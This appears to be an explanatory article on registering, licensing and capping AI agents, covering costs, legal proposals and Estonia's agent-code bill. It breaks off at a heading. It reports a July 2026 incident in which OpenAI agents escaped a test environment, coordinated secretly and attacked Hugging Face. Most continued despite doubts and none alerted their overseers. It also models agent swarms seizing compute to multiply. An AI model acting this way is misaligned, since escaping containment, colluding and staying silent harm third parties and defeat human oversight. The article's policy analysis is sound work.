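# Registries, licenses and quotas for limiting the creation of AI agents

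## How AI agents are created and why some want to limit it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or writing code, with little supervision. Companies and private users run agents to write software, shop and do research, and one operator can run thousands at once. Lawyers, computer scientists and legislators have proposed registers, licenses, caps, fees and quotas on computing power to track agents or limit their number. Others want people to stay free to start as many as they like, and some consider a complete register dangerous in itself. Governments have long registered cars and companies, but agents are much easier to create.

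### What happens when someone starts an agent

Every current AI agent runs on a model, which is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. To work as an agent, the model needs computing power, or "compute" (chips and the electricity to run them), and software that turns its output into actions, such as opening a web page or running a program.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own memory and task. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving running AI systems something like a serial number. It defines an instance more exactly, as one context window together with the user who opened it. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. Two chat sessions with the same chatbot are therefore two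 instances. What happens in one does not affect the other unless they communicate or act on the same thing, such as one person's bank account.

An operator who wants a second agent doesn't need to build or change a model. A provider that already has the weights loaded on its chips doesn't need to copy the file either, because the same loaded weights can serve many sessions. The second agent consists of a new context window and the compute used to fill it. In *AI Identity*, a report on how to identify agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note that thousands of simultaneous runs may share one configuration, and that by default an agent carries no memory from one session to the next.

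Agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of their work. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its programming tool, describes the usual arrangement, in which the sub-agent is a separate instance with its own context window, begins without the history of the main conversation, and returns only its result. The tool often starts sub-agents without a request from the user, who may not know how many are running.

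Every agent has a principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts and whom the law can hold responsible for it. An agent has no legal standing of its own, so responsibility has to be traced to a principal, which isn't always possible. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an invented case in which a household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, and agents from other companies join in. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because an agent in the chain approved the use of a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company claims the one that gave the approval.

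### What an agent costs

Developers charge for their models by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists an additional charge of $0.08 for each hour that an agent runs on the company's servers. In its example, a one-hour coding session on the model Claude Opus 5.5 takes in 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The session costs $0.58, made up of $0.20 for input, $0.30 for output and $0.08 for running time. The total falls to about $0.43 if the model has already processed most of the input once. At other list prices, including those of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the same token counts would cost the following before any charge for running time.

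| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Tokens for the same hour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $1.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | about $0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | about $0.01 |

Running an agent on Haiku for an hour costs about nine cents, including the running-time charge. Ten thousand such agents would cost around $925 an hour, which a small business or a determined individual could afford.

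These are low-end figures. An agent typically sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, so long sessions use far more tokens than the example. Actual bills are a better guide to daily cost. Anthropic says companies that use its programming tool spend an average of around $13 per developer per working day, and that the daily cost is below $30 for nine users in ten. Each developer may be running several agents. None of these figures gives the price of having an agent do an hour's worth of human work, which it may finish in minutes or fail to finish at all. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR, an organization that tests AI models, for the data to calculate that price, and learned that the calculation was much more complicated than it looked.

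For anyone who wants to limit the number of agents, how costs grow with each added agent probably matters more than how high they are. Token use in a team of agents is roughly proportional to the size of the team, so the hundredth agent costs about as much as the first, whereas an employer who wants a hundredth worker has to find, train and house one. Prices for a given grade of model also keep falling. Claude Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the version before it, and Anthropic still lists an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, nearly four times the price of Opus 5.5.

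### How many agents one operator runs

In September 2026, the largest well-documented team of AI agents, part of an internal OpenAI system, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the team had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. They reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens.

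That is roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one OpenAI used, the output alone would cost $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. The estimate is crude, since OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, but *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) also reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI assembled the team quickly. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the company moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes.

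Paying customers can also run sizeable teams of agents. Early in 2026, Arbel and colleagues wrote that swarms of agents were becoming more common, citing Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that could direct up to 100 sub-agents. By November, Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model on general sale, said it could direct hundreds of sub-agents or even more than a thousand.

### The July 2026 incident

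On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped a test environment that was supposed to be sealed off. According to METR's counts, as summarized by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, more than 1,200 agents had coordinated over an unauthorized message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

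OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), 1,200 of them found one another, divided up the work and formed a hierarchy with its own management rules. Many agents wrote in their notes that attacking a real company had nothing to do with the assignment. Most carried on, and one said this was partly because its peers were already doing it. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. The outside investigators, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, had six days and saw only a small part of the episode. They also relied on AI agents to read the records, and those agents sometimes missed evidence, so the account may be incomplete.

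The incident's implications for limits on the number of agents are less clear. All the agents belonged to one well-known company, OpenAI, which had started them deliberately. A registry might have shortened the five days it took to identify who was responsible, but only if the agents had shown their identifiers during a break-in, which seems unlikely. A limit on how many agents OpenAI could run together would have had more effect, if the group's size is what made it dangerous.

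Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, argue that the size of a population of AI agents can determine whether it grows. They model N agents that gain computing power without permission and use it to start more agents. In each period, a fraction μ of the agents drops out because their budgets run out or someone shuts them down, while a successful attempt adds κ new agents for each agent involved. If the agents work separately, each with probability q of success, gains and losses are both proportional to N, so the population grows only if q exceeds μ/κ, whatever its size. If they pool their work, the probability of success, p(N), rises with N, and the population grows once p(N) exceeds μ/κ. For example, if a tenth of the agents drop out each period and a success adds two agents per member, the threshold is 5%. Ten agents with a 2% joint chance of success would then shrink in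 number, while a thousand with an 8% joint chance would multiply, even though no single agent is more capable.

Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory and don't claim it predicts real numbers. They assume that the supply of computers to take over never runs short and that a large swarm is no easier to catch than a small one, and both assumptions favor runaway growth. The second is more plausible than it first looks, because 1,200 agents organized themselves in July and OpenAI's staff didn't notice in time to stop them. Crawley and Tanaka advise enlarging groups of agents gradually, under controlled conditions, and measuring how the group's abilities change, because a safe result with ten agents doesn't guarantee one with ten thousand.

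### The problem of lawful numbers

Existing rules already prohibited breaking into Hugging Face. A large number of agents that break no rule is harder for the law to address. Someone who starts an agent pays the posted price for compute and takes nothing from anyone, so the ordinary prohibitions on theft, force and fraud do not apply. Agents compete with everyone else for chips and electricity, as any buyer does, but outbidding others is not theft.

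Yet much of social life depends on limits that nobody had to write down, because each person has one body and a working day, and takes about two decades to raise. Suppose a town invites comments on a building plan, and one resident openly has a thousand agents each write a different, truthful letter in his name. He has deceived no one, but his neighbors' forty letters are lost among his. Or suppose a translator loses her clients to a firm running agents at nine cents an hour. The firm has done her no legal wrong, and its customers are better off. If this happened across enough trades and offices, people could be crowded out of work and influence, a prospect that some researchers call gradual disempowerment, even though no one had committed an offense. Defenders of free creation reply that every useful machine has done what the agents did in the translator's case, taking work from some people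 while benefiting customers.

People who want limits are considering five main instruments. A registry links each agent's identifier to its principal in a record that others can check. A license is permission that a principal needs before running an agent, subject to conditions, and the issuer can withdraw it. A cap sets a maximum number of agents, per principal or in total. A compute quota limits the computing power that a principal or country may use to run or train AI, but lets the holder divide it among any number of agents. A fee charges for creating or running agents and lets anyone who pays have more.

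One of the two main disputes is whether any of these measures could be enforced. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI cannot run without compute, so authorities could monitor chips and data centers, which are large and expensive. But anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose files are public, and run it on their own hardware. Otsuka and colleagues argue that because weights can be copied freely, nobody can guarantee that an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. Many organizations could not report how many agents they have even if they wanted to. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat their agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

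The other dispute is about whether the number of agents is a good measure of the harm. The 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem put few people out of work, if any, while one system that answers every call to a large company could replace a whole department and might count as a single agent. Displacement, meaning people losing work, income, influence or control to AI, may depend much more on what agents do and who owns them than on how many there are. Supporters of limits can accept most of this and still argue that the translator's trade and the town's comment period survived as long as they did because no one could add a thousand workers in an afternoon.

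## Registering agents so that each one answers to a person

Supporters of registration worry that when an agent causes harm, investigators can't tell whom to question. Chan and colleagues, whose 2024 proposal the later ones build on, compare agents with aircraft, whose maintenance and past incidents anyone can look up by tail number. If an agent floods an online forum with spam, the forum can cancel its access key or block its internet address, but the agent can turn up at another site a minute later, and that site has no way to tell that it is the same agent.

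The ID that Chan and colleagues propose has two parts. The identifier is a string of characters that belongs to one instance. The attributes are whatever else might help someone who deals with that instance, such as safety documentation, a record of incidents, or the IDs of the agent that started it and of any agents it has started. These links between agents matter most when there are thousands of them. Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent starts sub-agents through several providers to place the calls. If the telephone company stores each caller's ID, police who begin with one call can follow the links up to the first agent and the person behind it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police could often find the same person by tracing internet addresses, so the ID would mainly save time. The fraudster could also choose a provider that issues no IDs, unless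 the telephone company refused to connect callers without one.

Supporters of registration disagree about whether anyone should have to refuse agents without IDs. Chan and colleagues recommend only "limited experimentation" with IDs, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and for now they would slow down an agent without an ID rather than shut it out. Arbel and colleagues argue that law "cannot govern what it cannot see" and want refusal to be a legal duty.

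### One registration and one purchase

In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested a register of agents. The national register that Arbel and colleagues describe would work on similar principles. If the two designs were combined, a bakery owner who wanted an agent to order her flour would go through the following procedure.

1. The owner enrolls. She gives the register's operator her email address, a passphrase and a certificate that vouches for her, and an outside identity service confirms that she is a real person. An agent cannot pass this step on its own.
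2. Her computer generates a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically related numbers. The agent keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone can use the public key to check such a signature, but nobody can use it to forge one.
3. She submits the agent's name, its network address, its public key and its scope of authority, for example flour and yeast, up to $1,000 an order, until the end of the year. The operator checks that no other agent has the same name or address, verifies her signature, stores the entry under her account and adds a signature of its own.
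4. The agent finds a mill, writes an order for $400 and signs it.
5. The mill is the relying party, meaning the one that checks an agent's credentials before dealing with it. Its software looks up the public key, verifies the signature and compares the order with the scope. An order for $4,000 would fail here, much as a card payment over the limit does. Arbel and colleagues expect the check to take between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, and they note that browsers make similar checks on websites billions of times a day.
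6. If the agent misbehaves, or the owner no longer needs it, she deactivates the entry, and the mill's next check fails.

In SAGA, two agents that have already met can keep exchanging messages without consulting the operator until their token expires, after a set time or a set number of requests. A short-lived token limits the damage from a hijacked agent but requires agents to consult the operator more often. Syros and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on their system, including impersonation and the use of stolen tokens. Seven failed outright, and in the eighth an attacker with a valid token could continue only until it expired. The protection added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took 28 seconds or more.

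A valid signature shows only that the message came from someone who holds the private key, and that person may have stolen it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists stolen IDs among the risks, along with attackers who use an ID to single out an agent and its user. Chan and colleagues worry that people could be falsely accused when someone misuses their agents' IDs, and they advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. A genuine ID can also carry wrong information, for instance if a company updates a model and leaves the old safety document attached.

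### Thin and thick identity

The bakery's entry identifies only the person responsible for an order. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity and compare it to the rules requiring banks to identify their customers. In their story of the household whose agents used a defense contractor's network, thin identity would have let the FBI find out whose agent gave the approval.

They don't think holding the owner liable is enough. Suppose a Walmart employee killed several people and the law could punish only Walmart. The company might have hired carefully and had no way of knowing his plans, but the employee knew them and could have chosen not to kill. An agent's owner is often in Walmart's position. She can choose a good model and write sensible instructions, but if she has to watch every step, she might as well do the work herself. She may also be abroad, bankrupt or dead by the time someone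 sues.

The law should therefore be able to penalize the AI as well, which requires a court to know which AI acted. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a short restatement of the same three scholars' argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives an example with two companies' models: "Punishing Claude to deter Qwen would do no good." The scholars use the term "thick identity" for sorting AIs into lasting units, each with consistent goals. Sorting AIs this way is much harder than finding an owner. If seventeen copies work on one task, it is unclear whether they are one agent or seventeen. An agent may get new weights, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original remains. Two copies of one model may even work against each other because one has orders to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen.

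Arbel and colleagues avoid such questions by putting a company between people and their AIs. The A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation, is a company that people own and AIs run. It can hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners must disclose who they are. One AI receives the master key and can issue narrower credentials to others, letting one instance inspect network settings, for example, and another spend up to $100. Whatever an AI does with a valid credential counts as the company's own act. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee went beyond the job, but an A-corp could not, because its sub-agents would have no legal existence apart from it. Owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, though courts could reach their other assets if they had left the company with too little money or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

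Thick identity is then supposed to develop by itself. The AI with the master key needs the company's money to carry out its task, so it has reason to share wide powers only with AIs whose aims match its own. The Istanbul agent might let the Copenhagen agent only book a car to the airport. Companies whose AIs work against one another waste their money and close. The surviving companies behave like single agents with steady aims, so a fine can influence them.

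This is the most speculative part of the proposal. It requires AIs to respond to losing assets as a careful manager would, and Arbel and colleagues argue for that mostly by analogy with human firms. The swarm that broke into Hugging Face in July is ambiguous evidence. Most of its members carried on despite the doubts in their notes, which doesn't suggest much prudence, but they had no assets to lose. Thin identity doesn't depend on this theory, so a legislature could adopt the register without accepting it.

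Argentina may allow companies run entirely by AI agents without requiring a register of those agents. Under a bill its government sent to Congress in May 2026, these companies would carry the word "Automatizada" in their names. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a victim would still have no way to find out which company's agents did the harm. Fortune (2026) reported a proposal for Delaware that would confine AI-run entities to a supervised test scheme. Participants who followed the rules would be protected from liability, and supervisors could shut a system down.

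### Whether to make registration compulsory

Some demand for registration would arise even if no law required it. A mill that sells flour on credit wants somebody to sue, and owners may want the limited liability that comes with an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect this demand to be significant but see four gaps in it. First, a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, so had no chance to ask for its credentials. Second, a deceptive agent will show false credentials. Third, some buyers and sellers don't want a record at all, like those who traded on Silk Road, an anonymous online market for illegal goods. Fourth, businesses have reasons not to check credentials, since checking costs money and drives some customers away, and a business that never checked can claim that it didn't know.

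Under this proposal, agents that take economically significant actions would have to hold a valid registration and show it, and businesses and platforms would have to check it, as banks check their customers. The duty to check would probably be more effective than the duty to register, because a fraudster can avoid registering but still needs a bank, a telephone company or a cloud provider. Those companies can be located and have assets to pay damages. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. Unregistered agents would lose access to the regular financial system, and anyone who presented forged credentials could face criminal charges.

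People who act for themselves would face no new checks. When an agent did the buying, the mill would learn which A-corp it was dealing with but not who owned it, just as a shop sees a valid card while the bank keeps the cardholder's identity private unless a legal order requires disclosure. Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version covering only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and in their restatement they ask for compulsory registration only in such fields.

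Requiring agents to have IDs would most burden people who run agents on their own computers. Chan and colleagues point out that without an easy way to get an ID, these people would have to use a large provider or lose access to services. They suggest Let's Encrypt as a model, which automatically issues the certificates browsers use to verify websites.

Those certificates are also the best evidence that a mandate may be unnecessary. They became the norm without any central enforcement, after browser makers, search engines and others campaigned for them and browsers began to warn users about sites that had none. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, hopes for a similar effect from liability and insurance. He proposes three tiers of registration:

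- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system.
- Standard registration also records what the agent is for, who is responsible for deploying it, what data it may reach and how independently it acts. In exchange, the registrant gets legal protections, with limited liability as the main attraction.
- Full registration requires a surety bond, which is a guarantee set up in advance to pay people whom the agent harms, and a contract, readable by both people and software, that lays down how to resolve disputes. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out when agreed conditions occur, would hold the bond.

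Insurers could use the records to set premiums, and Werbach expects the arrangement to sustain itself in a way that "does not depend on government mandates".

This offer is attractive to a company that wants to operate openly. The bond would also help the injured pedestrian more than a register entry alone, because the money is already set aside. But the offer gives nothing to someone who doesn't expect to be found. Werbach therefore differs from Arbel and colleagues mainly over how much of the harm such people will cause, and over whether powerful gatekeepers would turn away unregistered agents without being required to. Browser makers did something similar with websites, but nearly all users reached websites through a handful of browsers. Agents may not have to go through so few gatekeepers, except perhaps the payment networks.

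### What happens to copies

Any register has to cope with agents that copy themselves. In SAGA, only a person can register an agent, so a copy can't get its own entry and can only use its parent's name and keys. Syros and colleagues regard this as containment, and up to a point it is, because an owner decides how many one-time keys a given caller may draw. Each key yields one token, which allows a limited number of requests. With 15 keys and 10 requests per token, the caller can make 150 requests, whether one agent makes them all or a thousand copies share them. But the register shows one agent where there may be a thousand, so nobody can tell from the entry which copy did something, and the owner can't deactivate one copy without deactivating all of them.

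*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which gives every copy of an agent its own register entry. Before an agent copies itself, software called a legal interlock checks the request against a policy that the owner wrote in advance. The policy states how many copies the agent may make, over how many generations, on which models and machines, and how long their credentials last. If the request passes, the copy gets a child entry in the register, with powers no wider than its parent's. If the owner revokes the parent's entry, all its descendants lose their authority too.

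A copy can ask a human to approve a doubtful act, but its parent can't approve it. If a growing family of agents sends more requests than the responsible person can review, the interlock can suspend further copying until that person catches up.

AULA therefore comes closest to limiting the number of agents, but each owner sets its own limit, so a company that wants a million agents can write that number into its policy. Blycha and colleagues also concede that the design doesn't stop someone from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside the system. They expect such a copy to get less done, since banks, airlines and other participants would refuse to deal with it.

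Even cooperative providers would find it hard to keep the family tree of instances accurate. Chan and colleagues note that a user can paste an old conversation into a new session, which breaks the link between them, or combine two instances in their own software, which the provider can't see. A provider could search a user's sessions for similarities that suggest a link, but Chan and colleagues would reserve such an invasive measure for high-stakes settings.

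### What a register does to numbers

None of this limits how many agents one person can register. In the SAGA tests, the operator's side of registering an agent took 0.21 seconds of computing, so one machine could register 10,000 agents in about 35 minutes. Each agent needs a unique address, but the address includes a port number, and one computer has more than 65,000 ports. Syros and colleagues claim protection against Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many identities to pose as many parties. Every agent's name contains its owner's, so agents with the same owner can be recognized as such, provided that the identity service doesn't admit the same person twice.

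The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft and not an adopted standard, would organize registration like the system that manages website names, with a central authority for policy, operators who keep the databases, and registrars. It would make identities more expensive by tying each one, where possible, to its own security chip or smart card. If a card costs $20, ten thousand identities would cost $200,000, whereas ten thousand software entries would cost almost nothing. But the draft also admits agents without such hardware at a lower level of trust, and it accepts virtual security chips, which cloud companies emulate in software and which may not each need a separate machine. A single identity could also stand for any number of instances unless the rules forbade it.

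*ERC-8004*, a standard for registers on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a portable identifier that the standard's designers call "censorship-resistant". An entry that no official can delete may suit agents that trade across borders, but it is of little use to a regulator who wants to revoke an agent's registration. Arbel and colleagues advise against blockchains for A-corps because the technology is designed for anonymity and to work without government.

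Companies can already use products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID to identify agents and manage them from creation to retirement. Blycha and colleagues object that such tools establish an agent's technical permissions but not who is legally responsible for it. The newsletter AI Frontiers also describes the infrastructure for identifying and tracking today's agents as inadequate.

The legal and technical schemes also count different things. The table shows how each might count a team like the 10,000 agents that OpenAI assigned to the Navier–Stokes problem.

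| Scheme | What one entry stands for | Entries for the 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | One instance | About 10,000, with links from parent to offspring |
| Arbel and colleagues | One A-corp, with any number of AIs | Possibly one |
| Syros and colleagues | One agent that a person registered | One if the rest are copies that share its keys, 10,000 if the owner registers each |
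| Blycha and colleagues | One agent or copy | 10,000 |

Arbel and colleagues don't expect owners to set up a separate A-corp for every instance, because each one costs money to register and fund, and splitting up a business makes it harder to run. They point out that AT&T does not have millions of subsidiaries. Having fewer A-corps than instances may keep the register short, but it leaves the number of agents behind each entry unknown.

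Registration shows which agents exist and who owns them, to the extent that owners comply, but it doesn't limit how many they create. Most of the stronger measures depend on it. Nobody can enforce a cap per owner without counting each owner's agents, or enforce a license that a relying party can't check. Registration may also be enough by itself when the harm comes from one person posing as many. A register could have exposed the resident who sent his town a thousand letters if he had signed them with invented names and the town had asked for credentials. But he signed them all with his own name, and the translator who lost her clients knew which firm had taken them, so a register wouldn't have identified anyone new in either case.

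## The first government registers: Estonia, China and the United States

Estonia may become the first country with an official register for AI agents. On November 12, 2026, its cabinet approved a bill that would let a person register an "agent code", a second identity number for software that acts in that person's name. China has proposed a registration platform for agents in a policy document, and a US senator has drafted a bill to register companies that provide agents. None of the three plans would do much to limit how many agents anyone runs.

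### What Estonia announced

The Estonian plan began with Eesti.ai, an advisory board that Prime Minister Kristen Michal set up to speed the adoption of AI. In June the board proposed "AI ID codes" for agents that act for people, companies or organizations, and Michal agreed. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the problem is that someone who wants an assistant to handle one task may have to give it access to all their accounts and data. If the agent had a separate identity, its owner could limit it to viewing data, preparing a document, or making payments up to a set amount.

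Some of the press took this to mean that Estonia would give bots legal rights, and a former minister wrote that the country was preparing for its first official non-human member of society. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes a much more modest plan, in which agents get a place in a system that Estonians already use to act for one another, but no rights or legal personhood. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, wrote it in a personal capacity.

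That system is based on an eleven-digit personal code, which every resident has. State registries, banks, pharmacies and schools file their records under it. The code isn't secret and appears on invoices and class lists, because knowing it gives no access to anything. To log in or sign, a person also needs a PIN and either an ID card or a phone-based equivalent.

Estonians can then grant each other powers. A company's accountant, for instance, files its taxes under her own identity. The tax portal records who granted her the power, what it covers and when it ends. The tax and customs authority alone offers more than 190 separate permissions. If the company's owner gives the same work to an AI agent, he has to lend it his own login. The portal then cannot distinguish the agent from the owner, and it has no record of what he meant the agent to do.

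Under the working design in August, the owner would receive a second code in the same format, beginning with 9 to distinguish it from a person's. A separate register would link it to the owner's ordinary code. The owner could then grant powers to the second code, much as to an accountant, and the portal could identify that a machine was filing the return, for whom, and within what limits.

### One code and many agents

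According to a June report by DigiconAsia, each agent would get its own code. Taavi Kotka, another former chief information officer of the Estonian government, argued for a different arrangement, which Ilves adopts. Kotka pointed out that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day, and so needs one extra identity to entrust to all of them. The owner could then replace the software as often as he liked without registering again.

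This suits agents because many of them exist for only a few minutes, so a register of individual instances would always be out of date. It also means that the register doesn't record how many agents each person has. A pensioner with one agent and a programmer with five hundred would each have one code. If powers attach to the code, as Ilves describes, only the volume of requests to the tax portal would distinguish the two. As with copies in SAGA, the programmer also couldn't take a power away from just one of the five hundred.

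In October the government narrowed the plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarizes a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, says the first version would have let people and companies register several agents each. The revised draft would at first let only individuals register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further.

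"One agent each" sounds like a strict cap. Read literally, it conflicts with Kotka's idea of a single identity for many agents, but I doubt the difference would matter much in practice.

In practice the limit would probably apply to codes rather than agents. The code identifies the person, but it doesn't show a website whether a request came from the agent the owner had in mind, a replacement, or one of twenty sub-agents. To enforce a true limit of one agent, someone would have to inspect what runs on the owner's computer.

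The code is also optional under the draft, so someone who doesn't want one can presumably go on lending an agent his own login, as people do now. And because the draft leaves out companies, they have no way for now to register their agents in Estonia. That excludes the operators with the most agents, such as OpenAI with its 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem.

### The critics and the minister

The ministry allowed 12 days for comments. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had criticized the bill by October 19, according to the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), while the other ministries had not commented. By the deadline, the State Chancellery was the only government body that had approved the draft.

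The most detailed public criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, said it could be dangerous if adopted as written, and advised the ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, told ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. He said the agent would also need a way to prove its identity and to sign, about as strong as the ID card or phone-based systems that people use. If its security were weaker and users gave it broad powers, the whole system would become less secure.

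To forge a signature made with an Estonian ID card, a thief would need both the card and its PIN. An agent that works through the night can't wait for its owner to type a PIN, so it needs a key that it can use unattended. Anyone who takes over the agent's computer, or tricks the agent with instructions hidden in a web page, may then be able to use whatever powers the owner granted.

Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, argues that people already take such risks by letting agents read their email, check their bank balances and buy plane tickets, sometimes with their credit card details. She considers this a reason for the state to regulate. She also says the codes would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own.

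That addresses the fears of commentators who objected to a non-human member of society, but not the question Ansper raised about how strong the credential would be. Vahtras's point about credit cards is a better reply to him. An agent with a weak key that can only prepare a tax return is safer than the same agent with a full login. Much therefore depends on whether owners would keep the agent's powers narrow, and people used to clicking "allow" on their phones may not.

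According to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), the cabinet approved the bill anyway on November 12, and it would amend the Public Information Act. The code's stated purpose, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), is to show whether a person or an agent took an action, and to make sure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and tied to a particular person. Supporters called the plan bold, and critics called it a PR stunt. The bill still needs parliament's approval, and no report of a vote had appeared by early December.

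Even with the law in force, a code would be of little use until the websites that receive it have rules for handling it. *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate €1 million project on that problem, run by the state's Information System Authority (RIA). The project covers retrieving information, taking an action such as filing an application, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. Permission to retrieve information shouldn't imply permission to act, and permission to do a task doesn't determine who has to sign. The project runs until April 2028 and will test these rules on one public service. If parliament acts quickly, Estonians could hold agent codes well before most public services have common rules for checking them.

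### China and the United States

China's Implementation Opinions on agents, dated May 8, 2026, include a registration platform. In Chinese government practice, "opinions" tell ministries and local governments what to work on, but seldom create duties for companies or private users by themselves. The platform's inclusion shows official interest, but a requirement that developers register would normally have to come from a later rule or standard. China could impose one quickly, since its regulators already require providers of many public chatbots to file their models before launch.

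In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026. It would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, register the providers of agents but not individual agents. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill, so the draft has no legal force.

Registering providers is much easier than registering agents, because there are far fewer of them and they have addresses, lawyers and money. A register of providers would give the commission someone to question about a product that misbehaves across thousands of households. It would help less in a case like Arbel and colleagues' household assistant, where investigators need to know which customer's agent approved the use of the network. The Estonian code, by contrast, can be traced to the customer but does not identify who made the software.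 Open-weight models complicate a register of providers. If someone downloads one and builds an agent at home, the law would have to specify whether the provider is the model's developer, that person, or nobody.

The efforts in Singapore and the United States are voluntary. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organizations to limit what their agents can reach and to keep named people accountable for them. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports technical standards for secure agents that can work with one another, including ways to identify them.

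No country appears to cap the number of agents a person or company may run. Estonia's limit of one comes closest, but it applies only to individuals who choose to register.

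## Requiring a license before an autonomous agent may run

A license would let an official refuse an agent even when its paperwork is in order, which none of the registers described so far would allow. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, Rep. Greg Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The owner of a food truck needs a permit before selling anything, must follow its conditions, and can lose it after a bad inspection. Several lawyers and computer scientists want something similar for AI agents, but they disagree about which agents should need permission and what an inspector should look at.

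### What a license adds to registration

When the bakery owner registers the agent that orders her flour, she proves who she is and sets the agent's limits herself. If the agent needed a license, an authority would decide whether it may run and could add conditions she hadn't chosen, such as requiring it to ask her before any order over $500.

The license would also expire, and the agent would have to stop unless its owner applied to renew it. The owner of a registered agent may set an end date on its powers but doesn't have to, so an agent she forgets about can keep ordering flour. The authority could also withdraw a license against the owner's will, and mills would then have to refuse the agent's orders. Withdrawal works only if someone notices the problem. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing in July.

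The drawback of licensing is that officials have to judge an agent before it has done anything, and harmless applicants have to wait for the decision.

In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell describes a light form of licensing modeled on credit cards. A private company, which she calls BISA, would license only agents that spend money, sign contracts or move financial assets. An agent that fills in forms or helps to debug code would not need a license. Customers would prove to BISA that they are legal persons and would be responsible for whatever their agents did. An airline would have to check an agent's license before selling it a ticket. BISA could revoke the license of a customer who used an agent for fraud, and shut down an agent that had been hacked. A company with 100,000 agents would need a single corporate license, covering only the agents that handle large transactions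 or negotiate with outsiders.

This resembles the national register that Arbel and colleagues propose, but with an issuer that can refuse. It doesn't limit the number of agents, and nobody examines how an agent behaves before approving it. The stricter proposals try to add that examination.

### Agents that nobody would be allowed to build

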